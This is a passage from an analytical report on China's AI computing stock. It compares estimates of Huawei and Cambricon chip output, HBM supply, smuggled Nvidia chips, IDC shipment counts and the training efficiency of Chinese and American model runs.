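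With about 25,000 from 2024, Epoch AI's Cambricon total is 135,000, well below ChinaTalk's 170,000. The difference is worth only 9,000 H100e.

### Following Huawei's parts

Estimates of Huawei's output differ much more. The US Commerce Department put 2025 output at 200,000 Ascend chips. The investment research firm Bernstein estimated 700,000, split evenly between the 910B and 910C. SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs, in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025). Bernstein's count is only 13% lower, but it represents 30% less compute at ChinaTalk's weights because it includes fewer 910Cs. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis, whose work is more detailed, and estimates 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs. It suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China.

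Many Ascends contain foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found processor dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. "Domestic" in these counts therefore means that a Chinese company designed the chip.

Chip factories make dies in batches on round silicon wafers, and some of the dies are defective. The proportion that work is the yield. For a 910C, the manufacturer then has to combine two good dies with eight stacks of HBM in one package, and some packages fail as well. The number of finished chips depends on whichever part runs out first:

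finished 910Cs = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)

Dies are the less serious constraint. A standard 300-millimeter wafer holds about 80 of the dies used in the 910C, which are roughly 665 square millimeters each. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 45,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines by the end of 2025. If SMIC gave Huawei 5% of that capacity for a year and half of the dies worked, Huawei would have about 1.1 million good dies, enough for 540,000 910Cs. If a fifth of the packages then failed, 430,000 chips would be left.

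Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls, according to Patel and colleagues. With the same packaging losses, those dies alone would be enough to make almost 1.2 million 910Cs.

HBM is much scarcer. In December 2024, the US government announced limits on HBM exports to China that took full effect at the end of the month. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between the announcement and that date, and Patel and colleagues put China's total foreign supply at 13 million. At eight stacks per chip, this supply is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs if no packages fail. Patel and colleagues also estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have produced about 1.2 million Ascends in 2025 instead of 805,000, and more than 5 million in 2026.

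Epoch AI used the same stockpile to estimate how many more chips Huawei could make in 2026. It assumed Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, and that 80% of packages worked. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs from this memory, at four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. Including failed packages, those chips would have used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

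The result is very sensitive to the packaging yield. At a 90% yield, Huawei would have used fewer stacks already and would get more chips from the remaining ones, so the estimate would rise from 280,000 to 410,000. At 70%, it would fall to 150,000. Because the remainder is the difference between two large estimates, a modest error in either one can change it a lot.

### Three forecasts for 2026

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to collapse once the foreign memory ran out. They estimated that CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, would make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

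Erich Grunewald made a similar forecast for 2026, expecting China to acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60% would be legally imported H200s and 25% domestically produced Ascends. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad. At 2.27 to 2.53 H100e per B300, the domestic Ascends come to between 180,000 and 200,000 H100e, or roughly 240,000 to 260,000 910Cs.

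A year after the SemiAnalysis forecast, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) gave a figure of 1.5 million chips. It summarizes Epoch AI's full study, which breaks that total down by memory type. The last column here uses Epoch AI's weights.

| Chip | Memory | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower Chinese memory instead of HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
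| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The three forecasts barely differ on how many chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM. Nearly all of the disagreement is about other memory, especially the slower kind in the 950PR. Patel and colleagues had dismissed that kind as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference, but Huawei intended the 950PR for prefill, which needs less memory bandwidth than decode.

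The evidence from 2026 favors the higher forecast. The market research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei shipments in the first half of the year, already about twice what Patel and colleagues expected for the whole year, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Huawei also reportedly expects AI chip revenue of $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. That revenue would average $8,000 per chip if Huawei sold 1.5 million chips, close to the 2025 average of about $9,200, but an implausible $48,000 if it sold 250,000.

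These figures don't show that Huawei will reach 1.5 million, because it would have to ship another 930,000 in the second half, and the 950DT was not due until the fourth quarter.

About 150,000 of the 430,000 910Cs in Epoch AI's total depend on its estimate that HBM smuggled in 2025 let Huawei save part of its stockpile. Epoch AI estimated the smuggling by looking for unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative.

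Timing matters even more for chips with Chinese HBM. CXMT was expanding HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, and a chip is finished about five months after work on its wafer begins. Most wafers started in late 2026 will therefore become chips in 2027. Epoch AI says its estimate for these chips fell by a factor of four when it accounted for the gradual expansion and the delay.

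Grunewald's forecast was too low for Huawei and, so far, much too high for H200s, of which it implied more than 430,000. These errors largely offset each other. Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 H100e for Huawei plus the 70,000 to 94,000 H100e from licensed Hopper sales would still fall within Grunewald's range of roughly 340,000 to 1.5 million H100e for China's total.

If Epoch AI is right, Huawei will more than double its cumulative compute in 2026. That would raise ChinaTalk's domestic total from 904,000 H100e to about 1.8 million by the end of the year, even without the smaller companies. Epoch AI's figures also imply that Huawei's average chip will fall from 0.66 H100e in 2025 to 0.59 in 2026, because the 950PR has a lower weight than the 910C.

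Cambricon reportedly aims to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026, but IDC gives it only 5% of shipments in the first half, or about 100,000 chips. Using the target as a forecast would probably overstate its output by a wide margin.

### IDC's shipment figures

IDC tracks shipments across the whole Chinese market, so its figures provide a check on both methods. IDC counted about 4 million accelerator cards shipped in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). Nvidia shipped 2.2 million, Chinese companies 1.65 million and AMD 160,000.

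IDC's figures for Chinese companies agree well with those from other sources. IDC puts Huawei at 812,000, against 805,000 from SemiAnalysis, and Cambricon at 116,000, against 117,436 in the company's own report.

IDC's count of Nvidia chips is more than four times the estimate based on revenue. Nvidia's H20 revenue implies sales of about 400,000 chips from February to April 2025. Adding January at the previous year's average rate brings the total to about half a million, and Nvidia sold none in China in the following quarter. IDC's AMD count is similarly high, at 160,000 cards in 2025 alone, compared with the 32,500 MI308Xs that ChinaTalk lists for all years.

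Timing could explain some of this, since a server maker may have bought H20s in 2024 and shipped them inside finished servers in 2025. But even if every H20 ever sold to China had shipped in 2025, about 700,000 of the Nvidia cards IDC counted would still be unexplained. Smuggled chips could account for some of those, but by ChinaTalk's central estimate there were too few to account for all of them.

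IDC therefore probably counts cheaper Nvidia cards that Epoch AI leaves out. Epoch AI tracks only flagship AI chips and their Chinese versions. It enters zero for lesser data-center cards such as the L40 and excludes gaming cards.

IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia cards in the first half of 2026, although Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese companies by mid-May. 凤凰网 notes that IDC doesn't say which products make up Nvidia's share or whether they include the B200 and B300.

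Without that breakdown, the Chinese companies' 41% share of cards can't be converted into a share of compute. The 1.65 million Chinese cards come to about 690,000 H100e, using Epoch AI's 2025 average for Huawei and ChinaTalk's weights for the smaller makers. AMD's cards add about 106,000 H100e if they are all MI308Xs. The compute from the Nvidia cards depends on which models they were.

| Assumed Nvidia cards | Average weight | Nvidia total (H100e) | Chinese share of compute |
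|---|---|---|---|
| All H20s | 0.15 | 330,000 | 61% |
| Three H20s for every H100 or H200 | 0.36 | 800,000 | 43% |
| All H100s or H200s | 1.00 | 2,200,000 | 23% |

The share of compute equals the share of cards only if the average Nvidia card is worth about 0.40 H100e. Nvidia's actual mix probably included some cards weaker than an H20 and some smuggled chips far stronger than one, so the share of cards could overstate or understate the share of compute.

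Card counts can also misrepresent the trend in compute. *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (TechNode, 2026) reports IDC's shares for the first half of 2026. Huawei, T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon together had at least 47%. Even if the Chinese share of cards rose from 41% to 47%, the Chinese share of compute could have fallen if Nvidia's remaining shipments were mostly smuggled flagships, or if Huawei was replacing 910Cs with 950PRs.

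### From finished chips to working chips

Analysts count chips at different stages between production and installation. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had enough dies for 1.2 million Ascends in 2025 but finished 805,000, so an estimate based on dies would overstate output by almost half. Cambricon made 127,673 chips that year and sold 117,436. Epoch AI tries to count chips that customers have received, whether or not they have installed them.

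Nobody has published a good estimate of how many delivered chips in China are waiting for a data center. A second ChinaTalk study, which starts from the computing that Chinese AI services need, gives some idea of how large the idle share might be. It finds a minimum need of 558,000 H100e and divides this by an assumed fleet-wide utilization of 20% to reach a total of 2.8 million. The other 80% would include installed chips between jobs as well as chips in transit, in reserve or not yet online, so the assumption can't give a separate discount for uninstalled chips.

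Chips also fail or become too old to be worth running, but neither Epoch AI nor ChinaTalk subtracts these from its count. Epoch AI assumes a typical life of three to six years and expects retirements to have little effect on the world total, because most of the world's chips are new.

That reasoning is weaker for China's legal imports, since Nvidia's large sales there ended in April 2025. If chips lasted only four years, nearly all of China's A100s would be gone by the end of 2026, removing 62,000 H100e, or 13% of the legal total. The A800s and H800s would follow in 2027, bringing the loss to nearly half of the legally imported compute in ChinaTalk's count. If chips lasted six years, most of that compute would still be running. Chinese firms have good reason to keep old chips running because they can't easily buy better ones.

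## Counting and discounting smuggled chips

Nvidia records the chips that smugglers take to China as sales to companies in other countries, so dividing its China revenue by the price per chip misses them. An analyst who adds smuggled chips to China's total should also subtract them from the totals of the countries where Nvidia recorded the sales. Published estimates rely on court cases, news investigations and online advertisements, and on a guess about how much smuggling has gone undetected.

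*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) explains why better data doesn't exist. American chip companies often don't know where their chips end up, and they have little legal incentive to find out because exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations. The Bureau of Industry and Security had just six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and Chinese law reportedly limits its investigations inside China.

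Public records capture very little chip smuggling. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth $13.4 million in total, enough to buy about 450 chips at $30,000 each. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

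### Turning partial evidence into a range

Analysts estimate the total with Monte Carlo simulations. They give each uncertain input a probability distribution, which specifies how likely each value is. A computer draws a random value for every input, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The middle result is the median, and the middle 90% of results form the 90% range.

Grunewald and Fist made their estimate for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Their main calculation multiplies the number of vendors selling banned chips in China by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 vendors in 2024. Grunewald and Fist assumed the true number could be half or double that, so they used a range of 38 to 150. Based on reported orders, they assumed each vendor sold an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month,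 or 204 to 12,000 a year.

A simplified version of the calculation comes close to their result. If both inputs have lognormal distributions, in which half the median is as likely as double, the medians are about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips a year, which multiply to 118,000 chips. Multiplying the two lowest values gives 7,800 chips and the two highest 1.8 million, but a simulation rarely draws two extremes together. If the sales range covers 95% of the probability, as in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the 90% range for the total is about 19,000 to 750,000 chips.

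The CNAS estimate for 2024 has a median of 140,000 smuggled chips and a 90% range of about 17,500 to 780,000. Besides smuggling through vendors, it includes a possible second route, in which one to ten Asian cloud companies each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips and divert 40% to 99% of them. Grunewald and Fist assigned a 75% chance that vendors are the only major route, a 20% chance that both routes operate, and a 5% chance that their whole framework is wrong.

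Most of the uncertainty comes from sales per vendor. Even if analysts knew there were exactly 75 vendors, the simplified range would only narrow to between 21,000 and 650,000.

That range assumes all vendors share one randomly drawn sales figure. If each vendor's sales varied independently, high and low sellers would mostly cancel out, and the range would shrink to about 150,000 to 260,000. The average total is the same either way. A chip shortage or police crackdown affects every vendor, but some vendors are also much bigger than others. Epoch AI's model allows for both by combining a market-wide shock with separate variation for each vendor.

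The evidence behind the inputs can also change quickly. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist estimated a 50% chance that a concerted smuggling effort would bring more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024, but their later median estimate was 11 times as high.

They also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 advertisements for servers with banned chips and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server advertisement and 400 per card advertisement, which implies a total of around 100,000 chips across all the advertisements. This is weak support for the estimate of 140,000, because only some sellers on one site gave a figure, some of the listings were probably fake, and the stock on sale at one moment isn't a year's sales.

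### ChinaTalk and the Supermicro case

ChinaTalk used the CNAS median for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025, which gave a median of 312,000 H100e and a 90% range of 176,000 to 565,000. ChinaTalk expected more smuggling than in 2024 because Blackwell chips were more powerful and because the April 2025 restriction on the H20 gave Chinese companies more reason to buy illegally.

ChinaTalk's median estimate was 240,000 until March 2026, when US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. ChinaTalk responded by raising the lower bound on smuggling in its model, which increased the median by 30%.

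The increase of 72,000 H100e is about half of the 141,000 that Epoch AI attributes to the scheme. Adding less than the full amount is reasonable because the model already included an allowance for undiscovered schemes, but how much less is a matter of judgment. Other hidden schemes also seem more plausible now, because this one was very large and still went unnoticed by the public for a long time.

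ChinaTalk estimates 452,000 H100e for the two years combined, with a range of 193,500 to 1,345,000. The lower end of this range is the sum of the two years' lower ends, and the upper end is the sum of their upper ends. Adding them is correct only if an overestimate in one year always comes with an equally extreme overestimate in the other. If the errors are partly independent, the range should be narrower.

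### Epoch AI's two estimates

Epoch AI made two estimates of chip smuggling through the end of 2025. The first covers chips diverted from the legal supply chain, and the second covers chips resold inside China. Every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

The diversion estimate starts with alleged cases involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for 89% of that compute. Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company with about 50,000 chips that Nvidia couldn't initially find. Epoch AI reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then divides the result by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have detected.

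A rough hand calculation counts three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others, which gives about 190,000 H100e. Multiplying by 80%, Epoch AI's central assumption for the share of reporting that is accurate, lowers this to 153,000. Dividing by 25%, its median detection rate, raises it to about 610,000. The full simulation has a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

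The detection rate affects the estimate most. The hand calculation gives 1.5 million H100e at a rate of 10% and 190,000 at 80%. Epoch AI based its 25% rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), but nobody knows whether chip smuggling is as easy to detect.

To estimate resale, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors by sales per vendor, as CNAS did, but used a wider range of 20 to 200 vendors in 2025 and a higher sales limit for the months of the H20 restriction. It assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers journalists could find, and scaled up the result to include the rest. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

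Epoch AI then averaged random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the range because a high draw from one estimate often offsets a low draw from the other. The range is too narrow if the estimates share errors, and they share some evidence, including five cases. If each run instead used only one estimate, chosen with equal odds, the range would be roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million.

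Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. In October, a contractor in the Supermicro case pleaded guilty (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*), but the co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The plea makes it harder to doubt that the scheme existed but doesn't settle its size. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, though it alleges that most of the servers went there.

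The evidence that Megaspeed smuggled chips has weakened. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) notes that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the company's chips, and that Megaspeed denies smuggling. But two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Removing Megaspeed from the hand calculation would lower the result from about 610,000 H100e to 435,000.

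Grunewald also cites a report in The Information, based on two unnamed people, that Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That is more than all of Epoch AI's alleged cases combined, though some chips may be counted in both. If the report is accurate, the low end of Epoch AI's range is hard to defend.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI compared the medians in chips and in H100e.

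| Year | Estimate | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 | 103,000 | 0.76 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 0.94 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 1.44 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 | 1.71 |

The estimates differ less in chip count than in compute because they assume different mixes of chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that about two-thirds of the chips in the CNAS figure were H100s and H200s, which count as 1.0 H100e each, and that the rest were A100s, which count as 0.32. ChinaTalk used the same CNAS figure but counted all 140,000 chips as 1.0, which adds 37,000 H100e to its total.

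For 2025, the main question is how many of the chips were B200s, which ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both count as about 2.5 H100e each. Epoch AI assumes a roughly even split between Blackwell and older chips, while ChinaTalk's average of 1.44 H100e per chip implies that about 30% were B200s. Epoch AI's 2025 median is 168,000 H100e higher than ChinaTalk's, with about 92,000 of the difference coming from its higher chip count and 76,000 from its newer mix of chips.

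The changing mix of chips also makes smuggled compute grow faster than the number of smuggled chips. In Epoch AI's median estimates, the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their total compute tripled.

The weight of 2.5 is for Blackwells in 72-chip racks. If all the smuggled Blackwells were instead in eight-chip servers, with a weight of 2.27 per chip, Epoch AI's 2025 figure would fall by about 35,000 H100e.

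### Dollar values and the Malaysia trade gap

Court documents and news reports often give the value of smuggled goods rather than the number of chips. In the cases that Epoch AI collected, the value predicts the chip count poorly.

| Reported or alleged case | Value | H100e | Dollars per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order of H100s, 2024 | $120 million (resale) | 2,400 | $50,000 |
| Aperia, H100s | $250 million | 10,000 | $25,000 |
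| Sales in China during the H20 restriction, 55% B200s | $1 billion (resale) | 44,000 | $23,000 |
| Supermicro, 50% B200s | $2.5 billion | 141,000 | $18,000 |
| Megaspeed, 80% B200s | $1.7 billion | 111,000 | $15,000 |

At these rates, a billion dollars could represent 20,000 to 65,000 H100e. Newer chips provide more compute per dollar, so compute can rise while spending stays flat. The price also depends on the seller. Epoch AI says resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, although Grunewald and Fist found reports from 2024 that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones.

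The most recent evidence of smuggling comes only in dollars. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion difference well. A smuggler has to hide the shipment from Malaysian customs, but the importer has less reason to hide it in China, where selling banned American chips isn't illegal. In October 2026, Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers declared as electrical components (Associated Press, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Such false declarations would keep servers out of Malaysia's export figures.

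But customs records from two countries often disagree for innocent reasons. Importers usually record where goods were made, while exporters record where they believe the goods are going. If a company shipped Malaysian-made servers to China through Hong Kong, China could record Malaysia as the origin while Malaysia recorded Hong Kong as the destination. The customs category also includes servers without AI chips. So the gap can't prove that any particular chip reached China, and Juniewicz claims only that the data are "consistent with" smuggling.

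Even if the whole gap was smuggled AI servers, it would represent 64,000 to 210,000 H100e at the table's rates. Adding that to Epoch AI's 660,000 would probably count many chips twice, because the total already includes an allowance for undetected smuggling. The gap is more useful as a check on that total. At $15,000 to $25,000 per H100e, 660,000 H100e would have cost $10 billion to $16.5 billion, so the Malaysian gap would account for a fifth to a third of the cost, which is plausible for one major route. This check can't rule out a much higher total, since chips could also have arrived through other countries or under other customs categories.

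### Should a smuggled chip count for less?

None of the three estimates counts a chip for less because it was smuggled. ChinaTalk adds its 452,000 H100e to China's total at full value. Epoch AI's reductions concern whether the chips reached China, not how well they work there. Grunewald and Fist adjust for utilization when they compare smuggled chips with China's other new compute in 2024, but they assume the ordinary H100 rates of 40% for training and 12% for inference. On that basis, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year and 6% of the inference compute.

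One argument for a discount is that many of the chips went to small buyers. A vendor told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and many of the sellers The Wall Street Journal found had only dozens. Chips spread over hundreds of sites can't work together on a large training run, but they can still run trained models that fit on one chip or server. Scattering therefore justifies a much larger discount for training than for inference.

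It also may not describe most of the compute. The two largest alleged cases involved tens of thousands of chips each, and a few big customers could have bought many of them. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings, reported by Bloomberg, that describe the AI developer Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, a leading lab can end up using smuggled chips even when obscure companies buy them first.

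ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia wouldn't service a large cluster of smuggled chips, so faults could leave part of it idle. But China has independent repair businesses, and owners can also buy replacements from the many resellers. ChinaTalk considers it an open question how easily engineers outside Nvidia can fix the hardware.

Failures alone would justify only a modest discount. If a tenth of the chips failed in each full year after purchase and nobody repaired or replaced them, the smuggled stock estimated by Epoch AI would be 12% smaller by the end of 2026. The loss could be larger in training, where one faulty chip can interrupt thousands of others.

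A buyer may also lack the switches and cables that connect servers into a cluster, or may have bought individual cards without the fast links inside a server. Cards made up about 30% of the stock implied by the advertisements that Grunewald and Fist found. But some Chinese companies advertised servers that they had apparently built around smuggled parts, so a chip that arrives alone may still end up in a server. Nobody has published figures on how many smuggled chips lack adequate networking.

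Without such figures, an analyst can only test how much a discount would matter. Counting smuggled chips at half their H100e value would cut ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e by 226,000, or 8%. Replacing ChinaTalk's median estimate of smuggled compute with Epoch AI's would add almost as much, about 210,000 H100e. Any discount for small, scattered buyers should also apply to similar buyers in the United States.

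## Adjusting the weights for training

ChinaTalk counts Huawei's 910C as 0.77 of an H100 based on peak arithmetic. That weight is right for training only if both chips reach the same share of their peak. Huawei's chips usually seem to reach a smaller share, and the evidence suggests a training weight closer to 0.4.

### Model FLOP utilization

That share is the run's model FLOP utilization (MFU):

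MFU = (tokens per second × necessary operations per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second of one chip)

To turn a peak weight into a training weight, an analyst multiplies it by the chip's MFU and divides by the H100's MFU. For example, a chip with a peak weight of 0.8 and an MFU of 30% has a training weight of 0.6 if the H100's MFU is 40%. Developers use different conventions to calculate MFU, so the two values have to follow the same ones.

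The usual rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Running the model takes about two of these, and working backwards through it to find how each parameter should change takes about four.

DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how much the conventions matter. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its layers consist of many small networks ("experts") and each token passes through only a few of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, which took 2.664 million chip-hours. Only the active parameters count towards the necessary operations:

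6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.29 × 10²⁴ operations

2.664 million hours × 3,600 = 9.59 billion chip-seconds

3.29 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.59 billion = 343 trillion operations per second per chip

The H800 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so this is 35% of its 16-bit peak or 17% of its 8-bit peak. DeepSeek ran most of the large multiplications in FP8 but kept some parts of the model at higher precision, so the real ceiling was between the two peaks.

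The numerator also depends on which operations are counted. In the attention step, a model compares each token with others, and the shortcut omits these operations because they don't involve parameters. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports two speeds for the same training setup. The lower speed counts only comparisons with earlier tokens, which are all the model needs, while the higher one counts every pair of tokens.

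| Operations counted | Trillion per second per H800 | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six per active parameter | 343 | 35% | 17% |
| Also attention to earlier tokens | 385 | 39% | 19% |
| Also attention to all tokens | 432 | 44% | 22% |

So the MFU of one run on one set of chips can range from 17% to 44%, depending on the definition. Huawei's chips are much less efficient on a common definition, but comparing the 17% with the 30% that Huawei reports for a similar model would make them look more efficient.

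DeepSeek's chip-hours also leave out lost time. The technical report gives a rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens. Multiplying that by the 14.8 trillion training tokens gives exactly 2.664 million chip-hours, so DeepSeek probably calculated the total from a steady rate instead of measuring it. At that rate the run would take 54 days. DeepSeek says it finished in less than two months, so interruptions can't have taken much more than a tenth of the time.

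### The H800's slower links

Nvidia made the H800 by cutting the H100's NVLink bandwidth from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. That left 200 in each direction, of which DeepSeek could use about 160. NVLink connects only the eight chips in a server, and each of DeepSeek's chips had a network link of 50 gigabytes per second for communicating with other servers.

DeepSeek designed the model and the training software around these limits. A common way to split a large model is tensor parallelism, in which several chips share each multiplication and then exchange their partial results. This takes a lot of bandwidth in almost every layer, so DeepSeek avoided it in training. Instead, it put different experts on different chips, spreading each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers.

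This creates another communication problem, because each token has to travel to its eight chosen experts, which could be in eight different servers. DeepSeek therefore restricted the choice of experts so that each token goes to at most four servers. The token crosses the slow network once per server, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips inside. That at least halves the worst-case traffic between servers.

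Even so, communication would have taken about as long as computation. DeepSeek developed a scheduling method, DualPipe, that has the chips compute on one piece of data while they send and receive another. Without this overlap, the run would have taken roughly twice as long. However, DeepSeek had to reserve 20 of each chip's 132 processor blocks for communication. MFU already accounts for this lost capacity because it divides by the whole chip's peak throughput.

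Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, is the best documented large American training run. All 405 billion of its parameters are active, and Meta reported using 15.6 trillion tokens and 30.84 million H100-hours. The shortcut gives 341 trillion operations per second per chip, or 34% of the 16-bit peak, almost the same as for DeepSeek's H800s. Meta reported an MFU of 38% to 43%, which includes attention.

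The match supports a weight of 1.0 for the H800, but not conclusively. Meta trained at 16 bits and DeepSeek mostly at 8, so faster arithmetic may have hidden a loss from the H800's slower links. But a mixture-of-experts model needs more communication than one like Llama, and DeepSeek still matched Meta. DeepSeek's cluster was also only an eighth the size of Meta's largest. According to Zhao and colleagues, the cluster's network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but policy and regulatory constraints limited it to just over 2,000.

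A weight of 1.0 also assumes that the owner can do what DeepSeek did. A team using standard software, or training a model that needs tensor parallelism, would get less from an H800 than from an H100. This hardly affects the national total, because ChinaTalk counts only 116,000 H800s. A 20% discount would remove about 23,000 H100e, less than 1% of China's compute.

### Huawei's own training results

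Huawei has published two detailed accounts of training on Ascends. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes training a model with 135 billion parameters, all active, on 13.2 trillion tokens. Huawei's Pangu team used 8,192 chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each, which is consistent with the 910B. The team first reached an MFU of about 43% by balancing the work among the chips. It then raised the MFU to over 52% by overlapping communication with multiplication and merging steps that had each needed a separate trip to memory.

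That MFU is higher than Meta's on H100s. If it held for all training, the 910B's weight should be higher than the one based on its peak performance. But it may not hold elsewhere, because a model whose parameters are all active has a regular workload that engineers can plan in advance, and these engineers work for the company that designed the chip. The MFU also depends on which of the 910B's several 16-bit ratings the team divided by.

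The second account, *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), covers a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, of which about 39 billion are active. The team simulated around 10,000 possible designs to find one that suited the 910B. Its first training attempt reached an MFU of 18.9% on about 4,000 chips. After the team reorganized the communication between servers and reduced idle time, MFU rose to 30.0% on about 6,000 chips.

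This model is similar enough to DeepSeek-V3 that comparing their training throughput avoids most of the arguments about MFU. Huawei's cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second, or about 243 per second per chip. DeepSeek's cluster processed 273 billion tokens per day, or about 1,540 per second per chip. After adjustment for the slight difference in active parameters, one H800 did as much training work as six 910Bs, whereas their peak weights imply a ratio of about three.

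By the six-operations shortcut, Huawei's chips ran at 57 trillion operations per second, or 18% of the 910B's usual 320 trillion rating, well below the reported 30%. Counting attention raised DeepSeek's figure by at most a quarter, and the same increase would bring Huawei's to 22%. The rest of the gap may come from longer training texts, which require more attention computation, or from calculating the 30% against a lower peak rating.

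### Meituan's 50,000 accelerators

In June 2026 the Chinese delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (Shen 2026, *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips*). Meituan's page for the model, *LongCat-2.0*, reports about 48 billion active parameters, more than 35 trillion training tokens and "millions of accelerator-days" of training. Meituan says it never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. Training took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as DeepSeek-V3 and about a quarter as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

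Meituan hasn't said whose chips it used. According to eesel AI's *LongCat 2.0*, Meituan's technical blog mentions more than 50,000 "AI ASICs" (chips designed for AI) but doesn't name the maker. There is still good evidence that the chips were Huawei's. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) reports from the launch that Meituan used domestic chips and had worked on fault handling in HCCL, Huawei's communication library.

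The model of chip Meituan used is harder to determine. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) conclude in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that it was probably the 910B, because Meituan said each device had much less memory than the H800's 80 gigabytes, and the 910C has 128. But a 910C contains two dies with 64 gigabytes each, so it would also fit if Meituan counted each die as a device. In *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, xyzlabs notes that outside observers have inferred the 910C from the same 64-gigabyte figure. Meituan also grouped its chips into superpods of up to 48 machines. With eight chips per machine, that makes 384 chips, the same number as in Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which uses 910Cs.

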